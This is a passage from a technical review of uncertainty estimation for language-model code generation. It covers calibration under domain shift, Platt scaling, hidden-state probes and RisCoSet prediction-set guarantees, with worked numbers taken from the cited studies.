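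But such a check could only confirm that two specifications are equivalent, not that they differ. In *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026), a language model writes proofs and the proof checker Rocq verifies them. Rocq rejects every attempted proof of a false statement, but the model may also fail to prove a true one. Suppose half of the statements are true and the model proves 80% of those. A statement without a proof then still has a 17% chance of being true. If this check were used to group specifications, it would never merge ones that differ, but it would separate some that are equivalent. The paper doesn't test any uncertainty scores.

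### Patches and coding agents

In SWE-bench, as *UTBoost* (2025) describes it, an agent receives a problem reported in one of 12 real Python projects and writes a patch. One set of tests checks that the patch fixes the problem, and another checks that existing features still work. Some of the original tests were so specific that they could reject correct patches, so OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that human reviewers had checked. An AUROC computed on the unchecked tasks would have the same problem as one computed on MBPP.

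Sampling-based scores are harder to apply to patches than to functions because each sample requires a complete agent run and two patches may change different files. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* reports that successful patches contained an average of 4.5 separate edits on SWE-bench Verified and 28 on DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five languages. The study also looks for unnecessary edits. These make patches with the same effect look different, which would lower any score based on textual similarity.

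One way around this is to compare smaller pieces of code. Ren and colleagues had GPT-4.1 nano write 20 versions of a class from the Python library requests, split each version into methods and measured the uncertainty for one method. It was low (0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1), and 18 of the 20 versions of that method were correct. This result covers only one method from one task, and scoring methods separately can't detect mistakes in how they work together.

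An agent also makes a series of decisions, and an early mistake can affect everything after it. But uncertainty at one step doesn't always lead to a bad result, because the agent may run tests and correct itself. A score for the finished patch therefore measures something different from a score for each step. Bouchard and colleagues tested only single answers and left agents to future work.

Most of the available measurements for patches are of agents' stated confidence, which Kaddour and colleagues found to be a weak guide when they tested models from 2025. The study of unneeded edits uses a much newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, as a judge but reports no uncertainty scores. There seem to be no published results for functional entropy or execution signatures on whole patches from current models.

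## Adapting an estimator to a new domain: calibration, trained probes and guarantees

Developers use labelled examples instead of a formula to set some parts of an estimator. They may fit a curve that turns scores into probabilities, choose a threshold below which a system withholds an answer, or train a small classifier to predict errors. These parts depend on the examples used to set them, so they can fail in a new domain even when the underlying score still ranks answers well.

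### Two kinds of change between domains

Let $g(s)$ be the share of correct answers among those with score $s$:

$$g(s) = P(\text{correct} \mid s).$$

A calibration curve is an estimate of $g$. Sometimes only the inputs change between domains. For example, the new questions may be harder, so low scores are more common, but answers with a score of 0.7 are still right as often as before. The old curve then remains valid, though it may be inaccurate at scores that were rare in the old data.

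The curve fails when $g$ itself changes. Suppose answers with a score of 0.7 are right 70% of the time on trivia but 40% of the time on code. A curve fitted to trivia then overstates the chance that a program scoring 0.7 is correct, and fitting it to more trivia questions won't fix this. Likewise, a threshold that lets through few wrong answers on trivia may let through many wrong programs. Sharma and David chose and tested their threshold for withholding programs on the same benchmark, so a developer can't infer from their results how well that threshold would work on a different benchmark.

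A change in accuracy is enough to change $g$. Suppose that the scores of correct answers have the same distribution in both domains, and so do the scores of wrong answers, but the share of correct answers goes from $a$ to $a'$. By Bayes' rule, the new curve $g'$ satisfies

$$\frac{g'(s)}{1-g'(s)} = \frac{g(s)}{1-g(s)} \cdot \frac{a'/(1-a')}{a/(1-a)}.$$

If only the accuracy changes, from half of the answers being correct in the old domain to a fifth in the new one, a score that used to mean a 60% chance of being right now means 27%. The AUROC stays the same, so the developer can't use it to detect the problem. To correct the scores, the developer only needs to estimate the new accuracy. Usually the distributions of scores for correct and incorrect answers change too, and then the developer needs labelled examples from the new domain.

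### Calibration that depends on the model's accuracy

The calibration figures that Bouchard and colleagues report for Gemini 2.5 Pro show how misleading a good result in one language can be.

| | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| ECE, length-normalised sequence probability | 0.015 | 0.435 | 0.521 |
| ECE, functional entropy | 0.152 | 0.206 | 0.110 |
| AUROC, length-normalised sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.588 | 0.529 |
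| AUROC, functional entropy | 0.829 | 0.662 | 0.745 |

Sequence probability looks almost perfectly calibrated on Python and very badly calibrated on SQL, even though its average is similarly high in both languages. The average is about 0.97 on SQL and must be between about 0.89 and 0.93 on Python, because the difference between average confidence and accuracy can't exceed the ECE. The score matches accuracy only on Python, where the model is usually right. Its AUROC is poor in both languages.

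The same thing happens between models. On Python, the ECE of sequence probability is 0.352 for GPT-4o mini, which solves only 51% of the problems. Scores that are usually low show the reverse pattern. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, CodeBLEU similarity has an ECE of 0.468 on Python but 0.086 on Java, where the accuracy happens to be closer to the average similarity between two programs.

Functional entropy varies less, with an ECE of 0.04 to 0.15 on Python, 0.16 to 0.22 on Java and 0.07 to 0.19 on SQL. This is probably because samples disagree more when a model is less accurate, so confidence falls with accuracy. Bouchard and colleagues write that their equivalence-based scores often serve as reliable probability estimates. That is fair for the three of five models whose ECE on Python is below 0.05, but not for Java.

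The direction of the error also seems to differ between languages. With ten samples, the group-count score is never lower than the confidence from functional entropy. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on Python, the group-count score has the lower ECE (0.080 against 0.152), which suggests that functional entropy's confidence is too low. On Java, the group-count score has the higher ECE for all five models, which suggests that the confidence is too high. If so, a curve fitted to Gemini 2.5 Pro's Python results would raise the scores and make them worse on Java. Part of the Java error may come from tests that reject correct programs, but a curve fitted to those test results would reproduce the tests' mistakes.

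### Platt scaling

The usual way to correct a badly calibrated score is Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to labelled examples. In the form that Spiess and colleagues used, the corrected probability is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a \ln s + b)}}.$$

Changing $b$ moves all the estimates up or down, and $a$ controls how steeply they rise with the score. Fitting picks the values of $a$ and $b$ that make the observed labels most likely. With $a = 10$ and $b = 1$, for example, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.62 and a score of 0.80 becomes 0.23. As long as $a$ is positive, the order of the answers stays the same, and so does the AUROC.

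In 2024, Spiess and colleagues applied this to GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2. They fitted the curve on four fifths of the data, applied it to the remaining fifth, and repeated this for each fifth. Averaged over all scores, models and tasks, the ECE fell from 0.32 to 0.03.

That improvement is partly an illusion. If a score contains no information, the best-fitting curve is flat and gives every program the average success rate, which brings the ECE close to zero. The researchers call this "bucket collapse". To detect it, they use the skill score, which compares the Brier score $B$ with that of a constant prediction equal to the success rate $p$:

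$$\text{SS} = 1 - \frac{B}{p(1-p)}.$$

A skill score of 0 means the predictions are no better than the constant, and 1 means they are perfect. Germany's weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast, and the researchers don't report the post-rescaling ECE when the skill score is below 0.05. The table gives some of their results for GPT-3.5.

| Task and score | ECE before | Skill before | ECE after | Skill after |
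|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, probability of the whole answer | 0.63 | −1.70 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| HumanEval, P(True), normalised | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| HumanEval, verbalised confidence | 0.22 | −0.24 | – | −0.05 |
| Line completion, average token probability | 0.46 | −0.87 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Line completion, P(True), normalised | 0.15 | −0.15 | – | 0.00 |

Rescaling moved the probability of the whole answer from the worst of the three HumanEval scores to the best. This probability already ranked the programs fairly well, but its values were far too low. Rescaling couldn't help verbalised confidence, because the model's stated confidence had little to do with whether its programs passed.

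Platt scaling also needs labels. In these experiments, it needed more than 64 labelled examples to achieve positive skill, and the results kept improving into the hundreds. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) argues that a single curve assumes the same calibration error throughout a task, although code and specifications vary a great deal. It proposes grouping similar samples and fitting a separate curve to each group, which may need more labels. If each curve needed about as many as in the 2024 experiments, ten groups would need more than 640.

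### Using a fitted curve on another task

Spiess and colleagues also fitted a curve on one task and applied it to another. When they moved the curve for GPT-3.5's normalised P(True) between HumanEval and MBPP, the skill fell only from 0.14 to 0.12. When they applied a curve for the probability of the whole answer, fitted on line completion, to whole functions, the skill fell from 0.12 to −1.28 and the ECE rose from 0.08 to 0.54. All of these tasks are in Python, so a curve can fail on a new task even when the programming language stays the same.

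Length probably explains most of the failure. The whole-answer probability is the product of the token probabilities, so it is much smaller for a function than for a line. GPT-3.5 solved 72% of the MBPP tasks, and the ECE of the whole-answer probability was 0.71, so the average probability of a function was about 0.01. For a single line, the average was at least 0.18. A probability of 0.01 is normal for a function that passes its tests but very low for a line. A curve fitted to lines gives most functions a low chance of being right, and a curve fitted to trivia answers of a few words would probably do the same.

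The two experiments differ in both the score and the distance between tasks, so they don't isolate the effect of either. But the researchers also found signs that curves for self-assessment scores transfer better to unseen tasks. This makes sense because P(True) comes from a single token, however long the program is.

A correction is more likely to carry over to a new domain when the distortion comes from the model rather than the task. Kadavath and colleagues tested a model whose further training to be helpful and harmless had made its probabilities too extreme. Dividing the logarithms of the probabilities by 2.5, then rescaling the resulting probabilities to add up to 1, largely fixed the calibration on three evaluations.

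### A classifier trained on trivia and used on code

Instead of correcting an existing score, a researcher can train a new one on the model's internal states. For each token, a language model computes a list of thousands of numbers, called a hidden state, and updates it layer by layer. A probe is a small classifier that uses one of these lists to predict something, such as whether the answer will be correct. Most probes are logistic regressions:

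$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

where $h$ is the hidden state and the training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$.

Kadavath and colleagues' classifier, which predicts success from the question alone, is a larger version of this. It is called P(IK), for "I know". They added an output to the model and trained the whole model with it. They sampled 30 answers to each training question. If 20 were correct, the training data contained the question 20 times labelled "knows" and 10 times labelled "doesn't know". The table compares a version trained only on trivia with one trained on the first four tasks.

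| Task | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, trivia only | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| School mathematics | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The classifier trained on trivia transferred better to Python than to predicting the last word of an English passage, so moving from text to code isn't always the largest shift. A change in $g$ is clearest on arithmetic, where the trivia-trained classifier ranked the questions very well but had a Brier score more than four times that of the classifier trained on all four tasks. Its estimates outside trivia were mostly too low. On school mathematics, which neither classifier was trained on, adding the other tasks to the training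 data turned underconfidence into overconfidence.

One reason for the weak transfer may be that P(IK) partly measures how hard a question looks. The researchers compared two models of the same size trained on different data. On trivia questions that only one of them could answer, each model's average P(IK) was only about 6 percentage points higher for the questions it got right than for those the other model got right. An obscure name may be a good sign that a trivia question is hard, but programming tasks are hard for other reasons.

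### Probes that predict semantic entropy

A probe can also learn to predict how much a model's answers would vary, so that a developer doesn't have to sample them. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers per question, computed their semantic entropy and used it to label each question "high" or "low". They then trained a logistic regression to predict the label from a single hidden state, taken either just before the model starts its answer or near the end of it. Training the probe doesn't require knowing which answers are correct.

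On four question-answering sets, the probes predicted high entropy with an AUROC of mostly 0.7 to 0.95. Adding a passage that contained the answer raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, although its training data included no questions with passages.

The researchers also trained probes directly on correctness and compared them with the entropy probes, using only text tasks. Both kinds predicted errors about equally well on the tasks they had trained on. On a task left out of the training, the entropy probes' AUROC was 0.02 to 0.11 higher, depending on the model. Kossen and colleagues suggest that entropy is a property of the model and is easier to find in its hidden states, while a correctness probe may learn features of one dataset, such as which subjects the model is bad at. Entropy probes can also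 learn features of a dataset. One of the four datasets contains many yes-or-no questions, which allow fewer distinct answers, and the researchers think a probe could do well there just by recognising the question format.

On code, any errors in the grouping carry over to such a probe. When an NLI model does the grouping, most problems have zero entropy, so the probe has almost nothing to learn. Bouchard and colleagues suggest training probes on functional entropy instead but leave it to future work.

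Rakasi and colleagues grouped programs by symbolic execution and trained probes on HumanEval to predict the entropy over those groups for three small models. The probes distinguished high from low entropy with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.89. They tracked correctness less well, with correlations from −0.20 for Llama-3.2-3B to −0.48 for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. A probe trained to predict entropy is unlikely to predict correctness much better than entropy itself does, and entropy from symbolic grouping is often only a moderate guide to correctness.

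The experiment is also very small. Each probe took 6,144 to 9,216 numbers as input per problem, but HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the probes could easily have learned accidental patterns. The reported accuracies are all multiples of 0.04, which suggests the test set had only 25 problems. This study is weak evidence about what probes could do on code with more training data.

### Using a probe to decide when to try again

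Rakasi and colleagues also used the probe to decide when a model should rewrite its program. The model first wrote a program by always choosing the most likely token. If the probe's uncertainty was above a threshold, the model wrote new versions with some randomness, up to five attempts. For comparison, a second procedure kept trying until a program passed the benchmark's tests. The table gives the change in the number of problems solved.

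| Model | HumanEval (31 problems), probe | HumanEval, tests | BigCodeBench (155 problems), probe | BigCodeBench, tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −3 | +2 | −5 | +15 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | −1 | +2 | −6 | +12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | −1 | +8 | +9 | +31 |

Using the probe lost 7 solved problems out of 558 attempts, and the losses on HumanEval were only one to three problems per model. Losses this small don't establish the paper's conclusion that acting on weak uncertainty signals is harmful, but the probe clearly didn't help. A likely reason is that it often replaced a correct first program with a random sample, which is more likely to be wrong.

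The comparison with tests is unfair because the same tests also decide whether a program counts as correct. Rewriting can therefore never turn a solved problem into an unsolved one. The gains measure how often one of the later attempts succeeds, not how well a developer without tests could do.

The same study's adaptive decoding method compares several continuations whenever the entropy of the next token is above a threshold. The researchers learned the thresholds on a separate collection of code. With these thresholds, the method lost 12 solved problems out of 558 across the two benchmarks. Rakasi and colleagues attribute the loss to the change of dataset, but they didn't test thresholds fitted to the new benchmarks, so the decoding method itself could be the cause.

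### Newer probes trained on code

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) had much better results on LiveCodeBench. A linear probe on Qwen3-4B predicted whether the model would solve a problem from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. Its AUROC was 0.842 after the researchers removed the effect of prompt length, which alone reached 0.657. The probe did about as well as functional entropy does on the same benchmark with other models, and it doesn't require generating extra programs.

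However, the training and test problems came from the same benchmark, and the probe may mostly detect difficult contest tasks, which would make it less useful on a company's own code. A score computed before the program exists is also the same for good and bad programs written for the same problem. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* therefore tests probes on later hidden states too, such as those at the first and last tokens of the code, and on the whole sequence of code tokens.

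Other researchers have started to test probes across benchmarks. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) trains logistic regressions on the hidden states of coding agents on one benchmark and applies them to another. It also retrains each probe on shuffled labels, to check that the result reflects information in the hidden states and not just the probe's ability to fit arbitrary labels. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) uses only the original data to choose which layer to probe, because a layer chosen for its results on the new data would itself be fitted to the new domain.

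These two studies use code for both training and testing. Nobody seems to have trained a probe only on programs and then used it on ordinary text answers. The closest result is from Kadavath and colleagues, who found that adding Python, arithmetic and missing-word tasks to the training data raised the AUROC on trivia from 0.864 to 0.873. Because that training was mixed, the result doesn't show how a classifier trained only on code would do on text.

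### Partial programs with a guarantee

Prediction-set methods return a set of answers that contains a correct one with a chosen probability, rather than scoring a single answer. For text, some of these methods remove doubtful claims from an answer and keep the rest, which assumes that the claims are nearly independent. Xu and colleagues point out that this doesn't work for programs, because a program's parts depend on each other.

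RisCoSet removes parts of a program and leaves gaps. In the passenger task, a program might contain `int(s[1:4]) > 60`, which wrongly reads the phone number. Removing the indices leaves `int(s[...]) > 60`, which a developer can complete correctly with `11:13`. The prediction set contains every program that can be made by filling the gaps.

To decide what to remove, the method represents the program as a syntax tree. Each node $v$ has an uncertainty $\pi_v$, the negative logarithm of its probability given the nodes above it. The method removes as few nodes as possible while keeping the total uncertainty of the remaining nodes within a limit $\lambda$:

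$$\sum_{v \text{ kept}} \pi_v \le \lambda.$$

Removing a node also removes everything below it, and by default the method can remove only one branch. A lower $\lambda$ removes more of the program, so the set is more likely to contain a correct solution.

The researchers choose $\lambda$ with calibration problems for which they have correct solutions. For each possible $\lambda$, they count the problems whose set contains none of these solutions. Suppose a developer accepts such misses on at most 10% of problems ($\alpha = 0.1$) and has 250 calibration problems. If the true miss rate were above 10%, 15 or fewer misses would be unlikely. The method's test gives a p-value of at most about 0.05, which is low enough to accept this $\lambda$ at an error level of $\delta = 0.1$. With 20 misses, the p-value would be about 0.47, and the method would reject it. From the accepted values it takes the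 largest, which removes the least code. The guarantee is then

$$P\bigl(\text{miss rate} \le \alpha\bigr) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where the outer probability covers the random choice of calibration problems.

Xu and colleagues tested this with three open models of 32 to 70 billion parameters, using random halves of each benchmark for calibration and testing. The guarantee held, but the method had to remove a lot of code to meet it. On MBPP with $\alpha = 0.1$, 92% of the sets contained a correct program, but the method had removed 82% of the program's nodes. The guarantee holds even when the token probabilities are poor, because the method then removes more code.

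The method needs accurate labels. To save time, the researchers tried accepting some calibration programs as correct without running their tests. When they allowed 30% of the labels to be wrong, the method removed only 3% of the nodes, but the share of sets with a correct program fell to 67%. Weak tests could have a similar effect without the developer noticing, because some wrong programs would pass and be labelled correct.

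### Why the guarantee doesn't carry over

The guarantee assumes that the calibration problems and the new problems are independent draws from the same distribution. A change in the inputs alone can break the guarantee. Suppose that 80% of the calibration problems are easy, with a miss rate of 4%, and the rest are hard, with a miss rate of 30%. The overall rate is 9.2%, which meets a target of 10%. If half of the new problems are hard, the overall rate rises to 17%, even though the rate within each group is the same. A calibration curve could stay accurate after such a change, but the guarantee covers an average miss rate, which depends on the mix of problems.

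A change in the relation between probability and correctness can do more damage. Suppose a developer calibrates $\lambda$ on Python and applies it to SQL queries from a model like Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gives its queries high probabilities whether they are right or wrong. Many queries would have a total uncertainty below the limit, so the method would remove nothing from them and each of their prediction sets would contain only the original query. If this happened to every query, the sets would contain a correct answer only 45% of the time, which is how often Gemini 2.5 Pro is right, however high the original target was.

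To restore the guarantee, a developer has to calibrate again with labelled problems from the new domain. For $\alpha = \delta = 0.1$, the method's test needs at least 32 problems even if there are no misses, because the p-value is then $e \times 0.9^n$, which first falls below 0.1 at $n = 32$. With some misses, it needs more. The new guarantee covers only problems like those in the new calibration set.
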